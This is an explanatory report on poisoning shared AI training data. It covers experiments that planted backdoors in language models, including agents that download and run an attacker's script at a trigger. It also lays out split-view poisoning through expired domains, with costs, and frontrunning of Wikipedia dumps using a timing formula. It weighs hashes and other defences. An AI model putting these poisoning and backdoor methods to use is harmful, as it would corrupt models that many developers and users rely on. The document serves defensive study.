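# Who Could Protect Shared AI Training Data from Poisoning, and Why Few Have

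## How training data reaches many models, and who can check it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that models trained on it behave as the attacker wants. It exploits how companies and research groups build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters (internal numbers) until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Most of this text comes from the public web. Anyone who has a website, or can comment on someone else's, can add to it, and nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of it. In post-training, developers train the model further on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

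Some poisoners want to make a model generally worse. Others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) judges that such attacks on language models in use remain largely theoretical. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The case for checking shared data therefore rests mostly on experiments.

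### The route of one web page

Suppose a gardening forum has a page on how to prune pear trees. The site's owner decides what the page contains, whether visitors need an account to comment, how soon a moderator removes spam, and whether automated programs may fetch the page. Some owners may be hostile themselves. Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners links to poisoned data to hide in their pages for AI companies' programs to find.

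An automated program called a crawler fetches web pages and copies them into a crawl archive. The best-known public archive belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new release roughly every month for anyone to download. The crawler's operator decides which addresses it visits and what it stores. Some developers of large models run their own crawlers.

A corpus maker then turns the archive into a filtered corpus such as FineWeb, DCLM or Dolma. It extracts the text from the page's code, drops duplicates, and removes documents that score badly on tests of language and quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these filters were not designed to detect text planted by an adversary, and that a small share of planted comments would get through. The corpus maker uploads the result to a dataset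 host such as Hugging Face, a platform that stores and distributes datasets made by others. The host controls who may upload and which scans run on the files. Finally, a developer downloads the corpus, mixes it with other sources and trains a model. The developer can filter the text again, and only the developer can test the finished model before release.

Hershkovitz calls the training pipeline a "sequence of trust dependencies", and the phrase fits. Each actor relies on what the previous one handed over.

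The pear-tree page may also sit in several corpora at once, each of them used to train models by different developers. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. People often use these existing corpora instead of building their own. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose FineWeb for three of their own models because of its quality, as many other groups might. It is harder to tell how far this holds for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they keep most details of their data private. Graf and colleagues caution that these developers' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope and filtering.

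The maintainer of an image dataset often publishes only a dataset index, a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Whoever controls an address can change the picture after the maintainer indexes it and before a user downloads it. Carlini and colleagues named this attack split-view poisoning.

### Why dilution does not protect

In earlier poisoning experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would require an implausible amount of planted text. This encouraged the hope that a dataset's size protects it, and that a few hundred bad documents would have little effect among hundreds of millions of good ones.

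Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

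Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and the team treated a rise of more than 50 as a sign that the attack had worked.

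The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. Those 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. Their share was about twenty times greater for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, yet the result was much the same. The outcome therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

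The same pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset some of the extra clean text.

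The study has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by frontier standards, and gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In its own account of the study, Anthropic added that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their documents into a training set, and less by the number they needed. If so, whoever controls what enters the shared data can do more to protect it than its size does.

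In later work, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of poisoned FineWeb text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor told the agent to download and run a script from the attacker. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Post-training therefore did not remove the backdoor, which worked on more prompts in the larger models.

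But 0.1% of that corpus is about half a million documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, using a rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with 250 documents. The two results do not contradict each other, because the 2,500-document attack targeted a harder behaviour and was tested after post-training. The weaker result also does not show that a larger corpus dilutes the poison, since the corpus stayed the same size and the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share. It does mean that nobody should treat 250 as the number needed for every attack.

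The evidence is mixed on how model size affects whether poison survives later training. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences, such as Boeing over Airbus, that needed no trigger in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. The effect of size probably depends on what the poison teaches.

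Dilution helps against random noise. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the damage random corruption does to a model's general performance as a power law, Δ(ε) ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted fraction of the data and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Both C and a vary with model size and training progress. An attacker who only wants to make models generally worse therefore has to corrupt more data as the dataset grows, a problem that someone planting a backdoor mostly doesn't face.

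In fine-tuning, clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a model instructed to answer in German write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists alone which of the two goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples of the same task under other names, they say, let the model link the trait to the name. The effect needs clean data that closely resembles the poison,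 and nobody has shown it in pretraining. Still, a reviewer could test a suspect dataset by itself, find nothing, and pass it on to be mixed with clean data that makes the poison work.

### What a check can prove

If size doesn't protect against poisoning, someone has to inspect the data or at least keep track of it. The available tools prove different things and are easy to confuse.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. An integrity check compares hashes to show that data has not changed since a given time. A signature is a cryptographic proof that a named party vouched for a file. Provenance is a record of where data came from, when somebody collected it and what they did to it afterwards.

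In the pear tree example, suppose a crawler captures the page on 1 March, and the archive's operator publishes a hash of the copy. In June an attacker breaks into a server that mirrors the archive and replaces the text with something malicious. A developer who downloads the file in July runs an integrity check, sees that the file's hash differs from the published one, and throws the file away.

Now suppose that the attacker posted a poisoned comment under the article in February. The crawler captures the page, including the comment, on 1 March, and the operator hashes the capture. Every later download matches the hash because the data has not changed since capture, so the check never detects the poison. A signature would not help either, since the operator would be honestly vouching for a faithful copy of a poisoned page. Provenance helps a little more, because a developer who knows that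 the text came from an open comment section can give it less weight, and if someone exposes the attack later, the record shows which corpora contain the page. But somebody has to examine the content to catch the comment before training.

### Who gains from checking

The actors along this route differ in how many models they reach, what they can detect, what they gain by acting, and whether anyone else can verify that they acted. The forum's owner affects one page, while Common Crawl affects nearly every corpus that draws on it. An actor is a chokepoint if so much training data passes through it that its action protects many models at once. A crawl operator can compare captures of the same page over time, and a corpus maker can search for near-identical passages across millions of sites. A developer can probe the model itself, but only after paying to train it. Outsiders can verify a published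 hash by recomputing it, but they can't confirm that a company's private filter exists or works.

Much of the trouble comes from who stands to gain from protection, a problem economists of computer security were studying two decades ago. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, observed that systems are prone to fail when "the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail". In one of their examples, from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might well pay 20 dollars to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but not to stop it from using his machine to attack Microsoft. In another, American banks generally had to bear the cost of disputed cash machine withdrawals, while British banks could usually blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had no reason to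 take complaints seriously and grew careless.

Dataset maintainers are in much the same position as Varian's computer owner. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a check costs a maintainer 50,000 dollars and saves 20 developers 10,000 dollars each. The total saving is 200,000 dollars, four times the cost. But the maintainer gives the dataset away. If it captures 5% of the saving, through grants or reputation, it gains 10,000 dollars, for a net loss of 40,000, so it does not run the check. It would have to capture 25% to break even. No developer will pay for the check alone, since that means spending 50,000 dollars to save 10,000. Six developers could split the cost and come out ahead, but each would do better still by letting others pay, because anyone can download the checked dataset for free. Economists call such a dataset a public good, and letting others pay for it free-riding.

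Ozment and Schechter (2006) generalize this in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Let bᵢ(A) be the benefit to participant i when a group A adopts a protection, and cᵢ the cost to i. Adoption is good for the group as a whole when the sum of bᵢ(A) − cᵢ over its members is positive. In the example, the sum is 150,000 dollars. But a voluntary participant will adopt only if its own benefit exceeds its own cost, and the maintainer's does not. Those who gain could compensate those who lose, but the gains are usually spread across too many people to collect. An authority could instead compel the participants who lose to adopt, but it would then have to fund the cost or expect resistance.

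The 10,000 dollars is the least certain number in the example. No one knows how likely a poisoned corpus is or what it would cost a developer, and Anderson and Moore note that people cannot manage such risks better until they can measure them better. A maintainer also cannot easily raise its 5% by charging for quality, because of what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. If buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they will not pay extra for a good one, and the good ones leave the market. Similarly, buyers cannot tell a carefully screened dataset from one whose maintainer only claims to have screened it, unless outsiders can verify the check.

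Hashes are also hard to adopt because they only work if maintainers publish them and downloaders verify them. Each side can reasonably wait for the other. Often the people who write the download software must act too. Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes to the maintainers of ten datasets and supplied a patch so that the most popular download tool could check them.

Ozment and Schechter describe the same problem with e-mail. Bob checks signatures and receives an unsigned message from Alice. The message is a forgery if she signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she never does, and Bob does not know which is the case. Accepting unsigned mail defeats the purpose of checking, but rejecting it cuts him off from everyone who has not adopted signatures. A developer who finds a dataset without hashes faces the same choice, and as long as most datasets lack them, rejecting all of those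 would leave very little to train on.

So somebody has to find it worthwhile to adopt a protection first. Ozment and Schechter list six ways to bring that about: requiring everyone to adopt it, requiring enough participants to adopt it that the rest follow, bundling it with something early adopters want, designing it to be useful within a single large organisation, coordinating a group to adopt it together, and subsidising it. Some protections have spread without compulsion. Anderson and Moore point to SSH and IPsec, two systems for securing connections between computers, which firms could adopt one at a time because each benefited internally. Fax machines spread the same way, since companies first bought them to connect their own offices.

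Hashes also catch interrupted downloads and failing disks, so an organisation that copies terabytes between its own machines benefits from them even if nobody else uses them. Screening for planted text offers much less to whoever pays for it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability and the clean one averaged 58.3%. A corpus maker who judges data by such scores would see no improvement from removing the poison.

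## Image datasets: hashes added after a disclosed attack

Image datasets offer the closest thing to a fair test of whether maintainers and users will protect shared data voluntarily. Carlini and colleagues found a cheap attack on ten published datasets, told every maintainer about it, and wrote part of the fix themselves. The fix, adding hashes, was standard and easy to publish.

### Buying a dead web address

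LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, lists the web addresses and captions of more than five billion pictures. It doesn't include the pictures, because they would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION explains in *Questions, answered* that it downloaded the pictures to score how well they matched their captions, then discarded them. Users may download the pictures from the listed addresses years later.

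The simplest form of split-view poisoning uses expired web domains. A domain's holder pays a recurring fee, and if the payments stop, the name expires and anyone can register it. The new holder can then serve any picture at an address that the index still lists. An attacker can't change the captions, which are stored in the index, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

To find out how much of each dataset was on domains that were for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain from each of two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed to find it. They ranked the available domains by pictures per dollar. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, or 0.01% of COYO-700M, about 75,000.

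Older indexes had a larger share of their pictures on expired domains. The share was 0.71% for LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day it came out, when $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures. This was because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the early domains had expired before the release.

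Poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M is more than enough to manipulate a model trained on it. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of the dataset, a fortieth of the number that $60 would buy, and trained a model to match pictures with captions. In 60% of attempts, they got the model to mistake a chosen picture for an unrelated object. They also got an image generator's safety filter to flag a harmless picture as obscene in more than 90% of attempts.

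They also measured how many people were exposed. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. Most of the roughly 15 million requests a month were unrelated to the datasets, so they counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, contacted all six domains, and made at least half its requests for those pictures. More than 800 downloads met this test in six months. The true number is probably higher, since the test excludes anyone who spread a download over several machines.

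To check whether anyone had already used the attack, the researchers searched for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, where a speculator was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted a changed picture. The maintainers therefore learned of an attack that was cheap and had been demonstrated, but had no known victims.

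### What the maintainers did

The proposed defence is for the maintainer to publish a hash of each picture next to its address, and for users to discard any picture that does not match its hash. If someone buys an expired domain and serves a different picture from it, that picture will fail the integrity check.

By the paper's final version, six of the ten datasets had added SHA-256 hashes, a standard modern type. Two older ones already had hashes. The table also includes three datasets released after the paper was first posted in 2023.

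| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Hashes of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Already had them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Already had them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after disclosure |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | Added after disclosure |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after disclosure |
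| LAION-5B (three datasets) | 2022 | 0.29% to 0.55% | Added after disclosure |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Perceptual hashes only |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | None |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | None |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | None |

Six of the ten datasets added hashes, and all six came from two organisations. LAION made four, and Google made the two Conceptual datasets. Five of the paper's nine authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, so among maintainers without such a tie, only LAION changed its practice.

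The makers of the three later datasets had less excuse, since the attack was public when they released their work. Three datasets are too few to represent everything published since, but they show that publicizing the attack was not enough by itself to make adding hashes routine.

The storage and work required do not explain why an image dataset would lack hashes. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all of LAION-5B come to about 190 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space the pictures need. Adding hashes to an old index takes more work because the maintainer has to download every picture again. One download of LAION-5B took ten machines seven days, according to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Adding hashes to a new dataset takes almost no work, because the img2dataset tool, which downloads the pictures listed in an index, computes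 and saves a SHA-256 hash of each one by default. A team that uses the tool only needs to publish them.

The hashes for LAION-5B protect against image changes only from March 2023, when LAION computed them in response to the poisoning study (LAION, 2024). LAION had assembled the index by September 2022 and discarded the images, so the hashes probably describe a later download, not the images LAION first looked at. Carlini and colleagues mention that the original files for LAION-400M were not saved. An image replaced before the hashing would pass every later check, though nothing suggests that anyone replaced one.

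The two accounts also differ on the type of hash. LAION describes MD5 and SHA-1, which are older and weaker than SHA-256. Two files can be constructed to share an MD5 hash, so a hostile website owner could have prepared a harmless picture and a harmful one with the same hash before LAION visited the site. The older hashes are still good enough against the attack in the paper, because the buyer of an expired domain would have to match the MD5 hash of a picture that someone else made, which nobody can do in practice.

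### A check that is off by default

The makers of FaceScrub and PubFig had published hashes years before but provided no official program to download the pictures, so users wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset. One FaceScrub script verified the hashes automatically, and one PubFig script could do so if the user ran a separate program afterwards. The other ten did not check the hashes.

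For the larger datasets, a better place to intervene was img2dataset, the free download program that LAION recommends to its users. It made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. By changing this one program, its developers could have protected most downloads of most image indexes. They accepted the researchers' patch as an optional setting.

According to the documentation on PyPI as of October 2026, hash verification is still off unless the user turns it on and names the index column that holds the hashes. The developers suggest it for those who want to be "extra safe", and warn that some of the rejected images are still good. There is no public figure for how many people use it, but the record of the FaceScrub and PubFig scripts suggests the number may be low.

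The developers could not have made the check compulsory, because many indexes have no hashes to compare. But the program could look for a hash column and use it where one exists. The developers accept dropping some pictures by default, even though they left protection from poisoning to the user. Unless told otherwise, img2dataset skips any picture whose website sends a notice that it does not want its images used for AI.

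### What strict checking throws away

They have good reason to be cautious, because websites routinely resize, recompress and crop their pictures, and any such edit changes the hash completely. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still online.

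Nearly all of the 1.8 million were presumably harmless, since the researchers found no attack in this dataset. Suppose an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the 3.3 million pictures, or 330. The check would have removed all 330, along with about 5,500 harmless pictures for each one. A team deciding whether to turn it on has to weigh a certain and visible loss of data against an attack that nobody has seen in practice. Most teams would leave it off, which does not seem careless.

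A newer index should lose less than a five-year-old one, but it may still go out of date quickly. The researchers compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with their own download from April 2022. Because the original files no longer existed, they compared embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a picture shows. By this measure, about 175 million of the 408 million pictures had changed within five months. The threshold was strict, so many of these changes may have been trivial, but even a trivial change makes a picture fail a hash check.

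A maintainer could recompute the hashes every year. This would restore most of the discarded images, but each update would also add hashes for any images an attacker had put in place since the last one.

Datasets could instead include a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to stay the same, or nearly so, when a picture is resized or recompressed. COYO-700M comes with one. It would save many of the 1.8 million pictures and catch a squatter's advertisement, but it would not stop a competent attacker. Many different files share the same perceptual hash, so an attacker can slightly adjust a poisoned picture's pixels until its hash matches the original's. Researchers have done this repeatedly against other systems that rely on perceptual hashes. Gradual adjustment does not work against a cryptographic hash, because any small change to a file produces an unrelated hash, which is also why harmless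 edits break the match. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a defence that avoids losing a lot of data will need new ideas.

Storing the pictures centrally would remove the problem, and at least one earlier image dataset did so, but this is unrealistic for billions of copyrighted pictures. Even with hashes, users must still trust the maintainer, who could be hacked and send different indexes to different people. To address this, the researchers propose a public log of what each maintainer has released, modelled on certificate transparency, which publicly logs website certificates.

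### Wikipedia's snapshots

In the paper's other attack, frontrunning, the attacker poisons the data just before it is collected, so the official copy already contains the poison and hashes cannot help.

Wikipedia is the natural target. It forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead offers dumps, which are downloadable copies of its full text. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a dump preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker therefore needs a bad edit to survive only until the article is copied, and in 2022 that time was easy to predict.

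English Wikipedia began a dump on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took almost a day. The start time was public and the pace hardly varied from one dump to the next. If t₀ is the start of the current dump, and an article's previous copy was made at time tᵢ,prev in a dump that started at t₀,prev, then the next copy will come at about

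tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev).

An article copied five hours and ten minutes into the last dump will be copied about five hours and ten minutes into the next one. Wikipedia does not publish the time of each copy, but the researchers could work it out from which edits the dump included. Most of their predictions were right to within about half an hour.

The researchers studied 18 months of Wikipedia's records, without making any edits themselves, and found that about 32% of reverted edits had lasted for more than an hour. From this and the errors in their timing predictions, they estimated that a single well-timed edit would enter the dump for at least 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to attack, and for one the figure was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so their timing is more predictable, and models for these languages also tend to depend more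 on Wikipedia. The researchers accept that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried this on a large scale, but a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

They proposed two defences. One is that Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied and would have to keep the bad edit in place for the whole dump. The researchers put the average time to revert vandalism at Δ = 2.5 hours. If the dump takes 24 hours, random ordering would protect 1 − Δ/24 of articles, or about 90%.

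That leaves about 10% exposed, but this figure cannot be compared with the 6.5% the researchers estimated for the attack with no defence. They made pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's timing to reach 6.5%, whereas the 90% relies on an average that a few very slow corrections pull upwards. Random order would surely help, but how much cannot be worked out from these figures.

The more thorough proposal is for Wikipedia to copy each article, hold the copy for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time, and then release it. Other users' edits would not be applied, because an attacker could use the delay to undo good edits. According to the researchers, moderators catch 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that gets through would fall from half to a tenth. Neither proposal would stop an edit so subtle that no moderator objects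 to it, and both work less well on articles that few people watch.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. There is no public sign that the foundation adopted either defence. It did rebuild the system that produces the dumps, but for other reasons. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), a page on the foundation's public task tracker, engineers say they aimed to guarantee levels of service and retire the old machinery. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records the January 2026 decision to publish the new files. The engineers called them more stable and did not mention poisoning.

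Some of the changes affect the attack by accident. Dumps now appear once a month, which halves the number of chances to attack. The new files also come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The hashes guard against tampering on the many sites that mirror the dumps, but not against frontrunning.

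The new system no longer works through the articles one at a time, so the formula above would not apply directly. It draws on an internal table of current article text that, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation updates daily. Whether this makes an attack harder depends on when the system freezes the text for export. Attackers could time their edits more easily around a single known cut-off for all articles than around the old schedule, while a delay that let corrections through would achieve much of what the researchers asked for. The old system also remains in place. When users complained, an engineer replied on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove its file of current articles, which is the obvious one to download for training a language model.

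The foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, provides the closest thing to a check on content. In April 2026 it added revert-risk scores to the data it supplies from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. These scores estimate how likely an edit is to be undone, and a customer could use them to leave out suspicious edits.

### Why LAION-5B came down in a day

LAION moved much faster when the problem was illegal content. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, and said outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took down its datasets on 19 December, the day it learned of the report. It complained that it had heard from a journalist one day before publication. It also urged everyone who had a copy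 to delete it or remove the links.

The confirmed links made up 0.000017% of the dataset. An attacker could have bought control of a share almost 600 times larger for $60, and LAION responded to that risk by publishing hashes and leaving the dataset online.

The law partly explains the difference. In its notice of the withdrawal, LAION (2023) cited its "zero tolerance policy" and an abundance of caution, and added that it had spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, required it to delete such data immediately. Possessing images of child abuse is also a crime in most countries, so both LAION and anyone who had downloaded the pictures were at risk. Nobody faced a comparable duty over expired domains. But the images also recorded real harm to children, and the press was about to publish the story, so LAION might well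 have acted as quickly with no regulator involved.

The repair took eight months. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave LAION lists of about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel supplied several thousand more. LAION compared them with its own hashes and found 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. It removed these and tens of millions of other rows that its filters scored as likely unsafe, then released the remaining rows, about 5.5 billion, as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

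LAION could make the comparison because it had computed hashes in March 2023 to guard against poisoning. Opening the abuse images might have been illegal, but the hashes let LAION's staff find them without doing so. The hashes therefore benefited LAION itself, whether or not any user ever checked them. The threat of poisoning had not given maintainers a selfish reason to compute hashes, but this benefit would have if they had known about it in advance.

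The method does not work for poisoned images, because it depends on a list of known bad files. Police and charities have spent decades compiling such lists for abuse images. Nobody has a list of poisoned images, and an attacker can easily make new files.

Withdrawing an index also doesn't remove the copies people have already made or the models they have trained on it. Hugging Face's notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled* shows that it disabled at least one copy of the original. Models took longer to remove. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway ML didn't take down an old version of the image generator Stable Diffusion until the week of the re-release, though Stanford had named it as the most popular model for making explicit pictures.

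People still download the cleaned index. One part of it had 1,781 downloads in a month on Hugging Face as of May 2026. LAION writes that the hashes from 2023 ensure that no unknown picture can enter a dataset built from its links. That holds only for users who turn on the hash check. The check is off in img2dataset's default settings, so users who keep those settings get whatever the addresses serve that day.

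## Common Crawl: a shared archive that records pages but does not vet them

Common Crawl keeps its own copy of every page it fetches, so an attacker who buys an expired domain cannot change the copies already in the archive. But the attacker can put new text on the domain before the crawler's next visit, and Common Crawl will archive that too.

### A small organisation with a large archive

Gil Elbaz, who had sold an advertising company to Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl says it has about 18 staff and an archive of more than 10 petabytes. Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme.

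Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest release. The crawler ran from 6 to 19 November and captured 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million domains. About a third of the page addresses were new to the crawler. The pages total 382 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), or 88 tebibytes when compressed, in 100,000 files.

The organisation does this on very little money. Its 2023 tax filing, *Return of Private Foundation*, lists $1.3 million in contributions and $600,000 in spending. In 2024 it spent $1.33 million, more than a quarter of it on pay for its executive director and chief technology officer, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*. For most of its history, nearly all the money came from Elbaz. His family foundation gave $500,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable.

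AI companies now donate to Common Crawl too. PPC Land, drawing on an investigation by The Atlantic, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023. Their combined $500,000 equaled the Elbaz foundation's donation and made up 39% of the year's contributions. In *Setting the Record Straight*, executive director Skrenta (2025) called such donations a small fraction of Common Crawl's operating needs. That fits the tax filing only if those needs include costs that Common Crawl does not pay itself, such as the hosting that Amazon sponsors. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, calculated that over 60% of 2024 donations came from donors tied to AI companies or data brokers, according to PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl* (2026).

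Skrenta says no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. There is no public sign that any of them asked for protection against poisoning, although the AI companies among them would benefit from it.

### How much current models depend on it

Mozilla Foundation researchers found in 2024 that at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl, a figure that Common Crawl cites. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl's share of the training mix at 60% for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT.

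There is no comparable public count for the models of 2026. Makers of open corpora still depend on the archive almost completely, as the figures for Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb show. Frontier developers depend on it less because they also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. PPC Land reported that, by the internet company Cloudflare's count, Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages in July 2025 for every visitor it sent to a website. Changes Common Crawl made to its own files would not affect the pages these crawlers collect, but a warning about a particular website would be useful to any developer.

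Common Crawl may also be losing some of the safer pages. In 2025 its crawler, CCBot, became the crawler most often blocked by the thousand most popular websites. Many of these are news sites with editors, while someone who wants to influence AI models has no reason to block it.

### The digest in each record

Common Crawl stores its captures in WARC files, a format that libraries also use for web archives. Each captured page has its own record, which contains the address, the time of capture, the page and two digests, which are hashes of the older SHA-1 type. The payload digest covers the page's content, and the block digest also covers the header that the web server sent with it. Anyone can recompute the digests with the free program warcio.

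They do catch damage. In *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, a thread on Common Crawl's user forum, Boxman (2024) asked why some of several million downloaded records were failing the check. A fresh copy of one failing record passed, and Boxman eventually concluded that a fault in his own download program had probably corrupted hundreds or thousands of records.

The number of records that would fail in the archive itself is unknown. Greg Lindahl, who wrote warcio's checking function and became Common Crawl's chief technology officer, replied in the thread that he had never surveyed it to find out. Some of the failures would be false alarms. Web servers often send a page in chunks, each preceded by a marker giving its length, and archivists disagree about how to compute the payload digest for such pages. In the August 2018 release, a software error added two stray characters to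 the records and made their stated lengths wrong. A corpus maker who discarded every failing record would therefore lose some good pages, just as users of image hashes do.

A more basic weakness is that each digest is stored in the same file as the page it describes. An attacker who broke into the storage and rewrote a page could also recompute its digest, and the record would pass the check. The digests therefore protect against accidents, but protecting against tampering requires hashes stored somewhere the attacker does not control.

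### The blockchain plan

To address this, Common Crawl announced a partnership in October 2024 with Constellation Network (2024), a company that runs a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can quietly change an old entry. The partnership's first phase was to cover only a subset of the data.

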